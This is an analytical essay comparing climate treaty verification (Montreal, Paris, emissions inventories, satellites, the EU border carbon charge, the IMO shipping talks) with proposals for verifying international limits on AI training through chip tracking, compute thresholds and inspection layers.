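The most obvious objection to praising Montreal's design is that almost any treaty could have saved the ozone layer. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and people could give up CFCs without changing how they lived. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, steelworks and home heating in every country. Barrett largely accepts this, noting that ozone loss harms everyone, whereas gradual warming may benefit some countries, and calling the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable". Downs and colleagues found that most early CFC cuts came before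 ratification, which also supports the objection.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that ozone depletion and climate change are alike in that both are caused by gases that last a very long time, and no country can make much long-term progress against either problem alone. If the United States had given up CFCs, that would not have stopped China from building a CFC industry as it grew richer. Barrett says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and the delay before China and India joined supports him.

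But the ozone problem was also easy enough to make the Montreal Protocol's design possible. Negotiators had planned to ban trade in goods made with CFCs, even goods that no longer contained them. Experts judged this impracticable, and the treaty worked without it. A climate treaty meant to stop leakage would need this kind of measure, because inspecting a steel beam does not reveal how much carbon dioxide its maker released.

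Broader trade penalties could be simpler to apply, but governments may retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when retaliation is possible, linking trade to a public good produces at best an assurance game, in which countries may still end up with less trade and no climate cooperation. In their laboratory experiment, players tried to impose the link more often when they could do it unilaterally, but they were more likely to succeed when they needed a majority, and the majority rule gave better results overall.

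The best test of the objection may be hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some ozone-destroying chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto covered them under the same emissions limits as carbon dioxide. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate treaty like Montreal could control such industrial gases better. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Montreal's members agreed to reduce HFCs under their own treaty, with its fund and a future ban on trade with non-members. China and India joined in 2021, and the US Senate approved the change in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. For these gases, the design of the treaty mattered. But HFCs, like CFCs, have available substitutes and few makers, and American manufacturers, who had the substitutes to sell, lobbied for approval.

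## Can promises to cut emissions be checked and enforced today?

The Kyoto Protocol set limits for rich countries and a penalty that none of them had to accept. Its successor, the Paris Agreement of 2015, has no penalty, and every member, including China and India, chooses its own target. Almost every government joined, and the agreement now has 194 members, counting the European Union as one, though the United States has left.

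### What does a member have to do?

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each member to submit a new target every five years, known as a nationally determined contribution, and to report its emissions and progress, but it does not require the member to meet the target. Under Article 4, members "shall" prepare targets that they intend to achieve and take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" them. A country that promises a 20% cut, passes a law to achieve it and manages only 5% may therefore have kept the agreement. Never filing a report breaks the agreement, even if the country beats its target.

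Negotiators chose some of this wording with the US Senate in mind. The final draft in Paris said developed countries "shall" take on targets for their whole economies. American lawyers feared this would make the targets binding, which would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the French hosts changed the word to "should".

Each new target is supposed to go further than the last. After three years as a member, a country can leave on a year's notice. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow treaty because it legally requires little beyond paperwork. Its defenders reply that Kyoto's binding targets drove countries away, and that voters, courts and other governments can hold a country to a public promise.

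### Who checks the reports?

The main document is the biennial transparency report, which contains the national inventory and an account of progress towards the target. A team of foreign experts reviews it for gaps and faulty methods, but the rules forbid it to judge whether the target is adequate. Other governments can then send written questions and discuss the answers at a session of the UN climate talks. The treaty requires the process to be "non-intrusive", so reviewers can recommend better figures but can't demand to see a power company's records.

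The twelve-member Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee can open a case on its own initiative when a country has not submitted a target or a required report, but not when a country has missed its target. If a country's figures contain serious and lasting errors, the committee needs that country's consent to examine them. According to its *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), members were still discussing in July 2026 which errors should qualify.

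The Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases over missing targets and reports in 2025, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Most countries had missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. By July 2026, twelve countries had ignored all the committee's letters. According to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, the committee later named the three that still had not answered in a note to its annual report: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. Beyond this, it can do little except offer help, recommend a plan and publish its findings.

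The table combines the committee's counts with later ones from UA.News and WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

| Step | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **New target, due February 2025** | 149 of 194 members by July; about 30 still missing by the time of the annual report |
| **First transparency report, due end of 2024** | 137 members by October, covering about 85% of world emissions |
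| **Expert review of the first report** | 84 reviews by July |
| **Questions from other members** | 49 members by July, with 37 more scheduled for November and 108 still to come |
| **Second transparency report** | Due 31 December |

The poorest countries and small island states may file their reports when they choose. By July, 105 of the other 119 members had submitted everything required. The reminders probably helped, although many countries would have filed late even without them. Every member also had a target in force, though those that had missed the deadline had only an old one.

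The second biennial reports will start arriving before many countries have finished with the first. Azerbaijan presented its second report in November, with an inventory running to 2024, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). A two-year gap between the latest emissions data and the report is normal. Rich countries also file inventories every year, but a country that files only the biennial report does not have to report its 2035 emissions until the end of 2038.

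### How does a government count its emissions?

For coal, the calculation is

carbon dioxide = tonnes burned × energy per tonne × carbon per unit of energy × share of carbon that burns × 44/12.

The last term converts the mass of carbon to the mass of carbon dioxide, using the weights of a carbon atom (12 units) and a carbon dioxide molecule (44). For example, a tonne of medium-quality coal might hold 20.9 gigajoules of energy, with 26 kg of carbon per gigajoule. If 98% of that carbon burns, the coal releases about 1.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Estimates of methane from cattle are cruder. Officials multiply the number of dairy cows by a factor that ranges from about 60 to 140 kg of methane per cow a year, depending on the region, and few of them have measured emissions from many cows.

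A country can use international default emission factors or its own, and its own are better if it has measured them honestly. Reviewers check whether the government has explained its choice. A rival can go further and compare the inventory with energy statistics. For example, it can check reported coal imports against what exporting countries say they shipped, or coal use against steel and electricity output.

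One such comparison exposed a gap in China's emissions figures. In 2012 Dabo Guan and colleagues calculated the country's 2010 emissions from both national and provincial energy statistics, and the provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes higher. In 2015, after an economic census, the Chinese government raised its figure for coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%, largely to include small firms that earlier surveys had missed. Burning a tonne of coal emits 1.5 to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra coal would have produced 0.9 to 1.2 billion tonnes, more than Germany emitted in 2012.

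Also in 2015, Zhu Liu and colleagues tested coal from Chinese mines and found that it held much less carbon per tonne than the default factor assumed. They put China's 2013 emissions about 14% below a leading international estimate. The two corrections can nearly cancel out. If a country burns 17% more coal than it reported but each tonne releases 15% less carbon than assumed, the estimate of its emissions hardly changes (1.17 × 0.85 = 0.99).

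Nobody showed that China's government had hidden the coal on purpose, and it published the correction itself. But outsiders had evidence of a discrepancy three years earlier and could not tell which set of figures was right. An honest error of this size is nearly as much of a problem for a rival as a lie, because a billion tonnes is enough to hide a broken promise by almost any other country.

### How uncertain are the totals?

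In its 2022 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science panel, estimated the uncertainty in world emissions at ±8% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and ±30% for methane. National figures may be more or less certain. Markets, customs posts and tax offices all keep records of fuel, but methane escapes from animals, wet fields and faulty valves, and nobody has a commercial reason to record most of it.

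Suppose a country reports a 20% cut in each gas, from 100 to 80, and these ranges apply to both years. If the errors in the two years are independent, the cut in carbon dioxide is 20 plus or minus about 10. For methane it is 20 plus or minus about 38, so methane emissions could have risen. If the country makes the same mistake in both years, the percentage cut is still right, which makes trends more reliable than totals. If a government wanted to cheat, its best approach would therefore be to introduce errors gradually.

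Official methane inventories can be far too low. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used measurements at sites and flights over gas fields to estimate that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60% more methane than the official inventory reported. Officials had based their emission factors on equipment in normal working order, but much of the methane came from a small number of large faults.

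Forests cause a different kind of disagreement. Governments usually count all the carbon absorbed by land they manage, including carbon that would have been absorbed anyway, while scientists' global models count only the absorption that people cause. The two methods differ by roughly 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and measurement cannot resolve the difference because it comes from the definitions.

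### What can instruments see?

Ground stations can check emissions of methane and industrial gases such as CFC-11 by tracing plumes back to their source. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to check because plants and soils take in and release more than ten times as much of the gas as fossil fuels emit. One solution is to measure carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that is present in living plants but has decayed away in coal and oil. Air with unusually little carbon-14 contains carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But the measurements are expensive, and few countries have enough stations to estimate a national total from them.

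Satellites measure how much sunlight the gases absorb on its way through the air.

| Instrument | Launched | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **TROPOMI, on a European satellite** | 2017 | Methane worldwide every day, in patches about 5.5 by 7 km |
| **GHGSat's fleet (Canadian company)** | From 2016 | Methane from individual sites |
| **Tanager-1 (American, for the non-profit Carbon Mapper)** | 2024 | Methane and carbon dioxide from individual sites |
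| **GOSAT-GW (Japan)** | 2025 | Both gases, over wide areas and selected targets |
| **OCO-2 (NASA)** | 2014 | Carbon dioxide along a strip about 10 km wide |

The main instruments measuring methane from space in 2026 are TROPOMI, GHGSat's fleet and Tanager-1. Tanager-1 can detect leaks of about 100 kg an hour, while TROPOMI detects only leaks of several tonnes an hour but covers the whole globe. MethaneSAT, designed to fill the gap between them, failed in June 2025 after 15 months in orbit. For carbon dioxide, OCO-2 can detect the plume of a big power station if it happens to pass over on a clear day, but the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to switch it off. Europe's planned CO2M satellites should map carbon dioxide much more widely, but the first is not due to launch before 2027.

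Researchers have already used satellites to test official claims. In 2006, Japanese researchers reported that satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, which forms when fuel burns, were inconsistent with the fall in coal use that China's national statistics showed for the late 1990s. In 2019, Scot Miller and colleagues used data from an earlier GOSAT satellite to check whether China's rules on methane from coal mines were working. They found that the country's methane emissions had kept rising by about a million tonnes a year from 2010 to 2015, mostly because of coal.

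A rival can therefore detect a large methane leak within days, but it still relies mainly on energy statistics to check a country's total carbon dioxide emissions. Detecting a leak also does little by itself to stop it. The UN Environment Programme alerts governments and companies when satellites detect large methane leaks, but by its own count in late 2025, only about 12% of alerts had received a response, up from 1% a year earlier.

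### Would a tariff make countries join?

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries willing to cut emissions should form a club. Members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested this in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50 the tariff had to be higher, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

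For example, suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes a year, and a carbon price of $25 leads its firms to cut 50 million tonnes at an average cost of $12.50. Joining the club then costs it about $0.6 billion. If it stays out, it faces a 3% tariff on the $200 billion of goods it sells to the club. Its exporters lose $3 billion if they absorb half the tariff, so the country joins. At a carbon price of $100, firms cut four times as much at four times the average cost, so joining costs $10 billion, and the tariff has to exceed 10% to make joining worthwhile. The cost of joining rises with the square of the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff rises only in proportion to the tariff rate.

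Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation. A tariff on everything a big country exports would probably provoke one in return, the danger Barrett and Dannenberg studied. The tariff would also break current trade rules, as Nordhaus acknowledged when he called for changing them. Poorer countries object that a uniform carbon price takes no account of who caused most of the warming. And members would have to check one another's carbon prices, since a government could tax its steelmakers and quietly return the money as a subsidy.

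No group of countries has tried the tariff he proposed. The Climate Club that Germany and its partners launched in 2022 uses his term but does not penalise non-members.

### Europe's border carbon charge

The European Union has gone furthest in linking trade to emissions. Its power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU gave heavy industry most of its permits free to stop it from moving abroad, but this also weakened the industry's reason to cut emissions. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) describes the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) as replacing the free permits and protecting European firms against competitors with lower carbon costs. The mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and has applied in full since January 2026.

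An importer has to buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, after deductions for the free permits that European producers still receive and for any carbon price paid in the country of origin. The certificate price follows the price of EU permits and was €82.32 for imports in the third quarter of 2026.

*Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase*, from Shanghai Metals Market, puts the charge on unwrought aluminium imported from China that August at €157.44 a tonne when the importer uses the EU's default figures for emissions. A trader who imported 100 tonnes would therefore owe €15,744. The charge implies about 1.91 certificates per tonne of aluminium after the deduction for free permits, and each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. If the smelter had already paid €10 in China for each tonne of carbon dioxide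 covered, the bill would fall to about €13,800. It would also fall if the smelter could prove its emissions were below the default, so foreign companies have a reason to measure their emissions and let an auditor check them.

Nobody has paid the charge yet, because certificate sales don't begin until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Importers must declare their 2026 goods and hand over the certificates by 30 September 2027. The penalty for a missing certificate is €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*). The charge will grow as the EU phases out the free permits by 2034.

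European officials collect this penalty from importers in Europe, so unlike Kyoto's, it does not need the consent of the country it affects. But it does not enforce the Paris Agreement, because equally dirty smelters face the same charge whether or not their countries have kept their promises.

Supporters say the charge encourages other governments to price carbon themselves, since a country that does so keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, Turkey passed a law to create one the same year, and Britain plans its own border charge from 2027. The timing is consistent with the supporters' claim, but China had been planning its market for more than a decade, and its carbon price is still a small fraction of Europe's. Exporters can also send their cleanest metal to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces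 their bill without reducing emissions.

Opponents call the charge protectionism. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account sympathetic to developing countries, lists the charge among their complaints at the November climate talks. An early UN trade study found some support for both sides. At a carbon price of $44, the charge would cut the share of Europe's reductions lost to leakage from about 13% to 5%. But it would reduce world emissions by only about 0.1%, and it would lower developing countries' income by almost $6 billion while raising developed countries' income by $2.5 billion.

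The charge is fairer than an ordinary tariff as long as European producers pay the same carbon price, which they increasingly will as they lose their free permits. But it puts only weak pressure on other states. Later modelling by the economists Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also found that carbon border taxes achieve little by themselves, whereas a tariff that a country can escape by joining a climate club can achieve a great deal. The EU's pressure also has limits. In an August 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge.

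### The shipping deal

Ships emit nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly outside any country's territory. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Ships above 5,000 tons would have to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay for their excess emissions. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, reports that these payments are expected to raise up to $15 billion a year from 2030, some of which would go to owners who switched early and to poorer countries.

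This would have been easier to enforce than a national target. Ships keep records of their fuel, and every ship eventually has to stop at a port, where officials could check its papers and detain it, as they did with oil tankers.

The United States opposed the charge and threatened its supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. When the draft came up for adoption in October 2025, members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstaining, to postpone the decision for a year. Even if the draft had narrowly passed, it might not have taken effect. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) notes that states with more than half the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, and Liberia, which registers a very large fleet, was among the opponents.

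In autumn 2026 observers thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of charges and rewards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. But delegates again put off a decision at talks in London that ended on 4 December. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* gives October 2027 as the new date and says a weaker version, with a gentler start and less revenue, could replace the original if members approve it in April. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so they can't apply before early 2029.

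The largest economy threatened tariffs against countries that wanted a carbon price, whereas Nordhaus had proposed tariffs against countries that refused one. The vote suggests that the threat worked, though some of the 57 countries that voted for delay may have preferred it anyway, because shipping costs matter a great deal to countries far from their markets.

### Can Washington and Beijing cooperate on climate?

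China and the United States are the two largest emitters, and agreement between them has often preceded wider deals. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national targets together, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. In 2021, when relations were much worse, their envoys still issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate talks and promised to work together on methane.

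In August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed after Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that November. A year later, the two countries agreed in the Sunnylands statement that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide.

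Rivalry interrupted climate diplomacy much more than it changed what China was doing at home. China had nothing to gain in Taiwan from raising its emissions, but it could withhold talks that Washington wanted. It did not slow its building of solar and wind power while the talks were suspended, and in 2023 it installed more solar capacity than the United States had installed in its whole history.

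China kept the promise about coverage. In September 2025, Xi announced a target of cutting net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. He did not say when the peak would come or how high it would be, so nobody can yet calculate the limit the target implies.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. It is now also leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new vote in the Senate, which approved it in 1992.

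Until February, the United States must still report its emissions under the convention, but it did not in 2025. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) adds that the Environmental Protection Agency is moving to end the programme under which large plants report theirs. Outsiders can still estimate American carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but without the plant reports it would be harder to tell which sites caused a change.

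The UN estimates that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will add about 0.1°C of warming, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). No country has penalized the United States for leaving, and China has not used the withdrawal as a reason to drop its own targets. Burning less coal gives a country cleaner air and lower fuel bills whatever its rival does.

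### What did the talks in Antalya fail to agree?

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, and ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. For the first time since 2009, it produced no "cover decision", the text that sets out the main political conclusions. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of moving away from fossil fuels, which governments had accepted in Dubai in 2023. The final draft instead encouraged carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys for storage underground or other uses. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

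The two sides disagree about who caused the failure. According to the European Parliament's account, more than 130 members refused a text without the fossil fuel language. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU. They say that the figure of 130 "fell flat" in the room, and they count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the EU's demand. Those groups were divided, so neither number is reliable. The numbers mattered little anyway, because under consensus either side could block the other.

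According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, governments extended until November 2029, in other decisions, a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition, and agreed how to continue work on measuring adaptation to a hotter climate. They did not agree to extend the programme on cutting emissions. Even without a cover decision, the Paris Agreement still requires countries to submit targets and reports. The rejected draft would not have obliged any country to burn less coal or oil.

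### What does consensus cost?

The climate convention's members never adopted a voting rule, because they could not agree on one in the 1990s. They decide by consensus, which usually means that nobody formally objects. In 2010 the chair of the talks in Cancún declared consensus over Bolivia's protest, but a chair can't easily ignore Saudi Arabia and Russia, or the whole EU. The members discussed how they make decisions again in Antalya, but could not reach consensus and postponed the matter until the next conference, in Ethiopia.

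Consensus is slow and favours vague language. It also gives a country that profits from delay the same power as one that is about to lose its land to the sea. Majority voting would have produced a stronger statement in Antalya if the EU's count was right. It would have made less difference to emissions, since each country would still choose its own target, and a majority can't make Saudi Arabia close an oil field. A majority can also choose delay, as it did in the IMO's shipping vote. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule worked better because a trade ban backed it.

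Smaller groups of countries can go ahead without the rest, as Europe has done with its carbon border charge, but they then lose the approval of the countries they most need to influence.

### Are cheap solar panels doing more than the treaty?

Between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and the cost of batteries fell by slightly more. In many places a new solar farm is now cheaper than a new coal plant. A country that builds solar because it is cheaper doesn't need inspections or penalties to make it do so, much as the United States had reason to give up CFCs whatever other countries did. Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Down To Earth, sees China's approach to the talks as a sign of its growing emphasis on trade and investment in clean technology.

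Falling prices for clean electricity and electric cars probably now do more to cut emissions in those sectors than treaty obligations do. The Paris Agreement may deserve some of the credit, since it showed investors that governments wanted these products. But German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy had already greatly reduced the cost of solar panels before 2015, and nobody can say how fast prices would have fallen without the agreement.

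Cheap clean energy has not been enough to stop carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels from rising, and they reached another record in 2025. Some clean energy is used in addition to fossil fuels instead of replacing them, and steel, cement and long-distance shipping still have few cheap substitutes for fossil fuels. The Associated Press's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported in October that the world was heading for more warming than experts had projected a year earlier.

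Low costs don't guarantee action either. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the oil, gas and coal industries could avoid about 30% of their methane emissions at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they saved. Many companies don't fix their leaks because they can earn more by investing elsewhere, or because they have never looked for them. A rule requiring companies to search for leaks and repair them can cut emissions that prices have not, and satellites make compliance much easier to check.

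## How could a rival check limits on AI?

A satellite that detects a methane plume gives other countries most of what they need to know about the leak. A photograph of a data centre is much less useful because it doesn't show what the chips are computing. A rival therefore has to account for the other side's chips and find out what they are running, ideally without learning their owner's secrets.

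### Which limits leave a trace?

Governments could limit AI at several points, and outsiders can see much more at some of them than at others.

| What the agreement limits | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|
| **Making AI chips** | A few very large factories and their suppliers |
| **Size of training runs** | Thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, with their power lines and cooling |
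| **Deployment** (running finished models for users) | Large services need large data centres, but a small one needs only a few chips |
| **Research** | Mostly people, publications and small experiments |
| **Military uses** | Very little, since new software does not change how a drone or missile looks |

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Most proposals therefore start with chips, even when the aim is to limit what AI can do.

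### What would the draft agreement limit?

One of the most detailed draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They measure computing power in H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia.

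| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations** | Banned |
| **Any other training with more than 10²² operations** | Allowed with advance approval, approved methods and monitoring |
| **Training with less than 10²² operations** | Allowed without approval |
| **Holding more computing power than 16 H100s in one place or network** | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

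The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a thousand times lower than the one in the two-country promise described at the start. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it, taking about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the authors count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare their chips.

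Before a monitored run, the developer would have to give the coalition's technical staff its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

Members could also ask for challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. This is a serious weakness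 in a treaty meant to reassure two rivals about each other. The draft partly makes up for it by giving both countries everything the technical staff collect and leaving them free to use their own spies and satellites.

### Following the chips

AI chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them and the parts and tools they require. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to watch factories there as well.

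Taiwan might not be able to sign the treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Inspectors would start at the factories that make the processors and memory and follow each new chip through testing and assembly until it was installed in a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had confirmed its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as broken and repair them later.

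Millions of chips are already in use. Each member would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented chips.

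Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, but those records show only where a chip went first. By one estimate, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

Large undeclared sites would be fairly easy to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs substations and heavy power lines, which satellites can detect along with its waste heat. A country could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, but inspectors could visit all the smelters. By one estimate, intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

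Finding smaller sites would depend more on people. Investigators could watch the black market, interview the technicians who install cooling equipment and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at linking several small sites for one training run.

### How many hidden chips would be enough?

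Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed for ordinary AI arithmetic. It performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁴ operations take about 29,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need about five years to do this, and 1,000 chips would need about a month.

The draft gives two years for 16 chips because it assumes that they use faster, less precise arithmetic and reach half their top speed, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows both speeds, with the methods that the authors rate as most useful for a foreign verifier.

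| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Time at 10¹⁵ a second | Power for the chips alone | Best ways to find them from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 5 years | 2 years | 11 kW | Supply records, black market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| **100** | 10 months | 4 months | 70 kW | The same, plus inspections |
| **1,000** | 1 month | 12 days | 0.7 MW | The same, with some help from satellites |
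| **10,000** | 3 days | 1 day | 7 MW | Satellites and electricity data as well |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 3 hours | 70 MW | Satellites, electricity data, supply records |

The hardest size to police is a group of around 1,000 chips, which could finish a forbidden run in a month or less but might fit in an ordinary commercial building. The authors acknowledge that it is unclear how easily anyone could find a site of this size. In their timetable, registering 16-chip groups lasts into the second year, although the treaty text allows only 120 days.

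Small errors in the register would also matter. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, the missing 4,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, but would need 20 years to perform 10²⁷. A low limit on training therefore requires a much more accurate count of chips than a high one. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can hide enough material for a bomb.

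Defenders of the draft can reply that one hidden run slightly above 10²⁴ would not be a disaster. The draft sets the limit below the estimated level at which models become dangerous, so a cheater would have to exceed it by a wide margin to train a dangerous model, which takes more chips or more time. This is a good reason to set the limit low, but better algorithms would steadily reduce that margin.

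### How can a verifier check work it isn't allowed to see?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and four colleagues, divides verification into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the developer have chips it hasn't declared? A cheater will look for the question inspectors answer worst, so a system that does very well on three of them can still fail.

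A verifier could check that declared work is real by repeating some of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training. For each copy, it hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data. The string does not reveal the data, but it stops matching if the developer changes the data. The verifier then picks some stretches of training at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results.

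If the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and fakes 50 of them, repeating 100 stretches chosen at random has a better than 99% chance of including at least one fake. But AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated, so the test has to allow small differences, and a skilled cheater might produce false records that stay within that margin. Researchers are working on further tests to catch this.

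Repeating samples of the declared work cannot show that the developer declared everything. To check that, the verifier has to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 99% of them, the remaining 30,000 are just enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations. The same gap would be harmless under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because even the data centre's full capacity for the month would fall well short of that limit. Power meters could help to find hidden work, since chips that are also doing undeclared work will use more electricity than the declared work needs or take unusually long to finish it.

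Inspectors could also check the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but no code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. However, at the slower speed in the table, a single group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven months, so this method also suits a higher limit better.

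Finally, the chips themselves could keep records. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could sign a record of everything the chip does. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and shows the two sides only the result. A verifier could use it to test a model for dangerous abilities without getting a copy of the model or revealing the test questions to the developer.

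All these methods produce sensitive data that someone has to analyse. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival governments would build and guard together. Developers would send it encrypted records, and the centre would release only the verdict. The RAND paper describes a version in which the verifier supplies and runs the computers while the developer controls everything that leaves the room, including radio signals and anything in the inspectors' pockets.

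### Six layers of checking

The RAND paper groups the methods into six "layers". Each layer is supposed to answer all four questions by itself, so that if one fails, another may still catch a cheater.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main problem | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Security features in AI chips** | Chips record and sign what they do | The clearest view of the work itself | Hackers have often beaten such features, and each side may distrust the other's chips | Basic versions exist, but probably can't withstand a determined state |
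| **2. Network taps** | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips | Needs research and testing |
| **3. Physical sensors** | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of work | Can be added to existing chips | Nobody yet knows how to analyse the readings reliably | Needs research and trusted computers |
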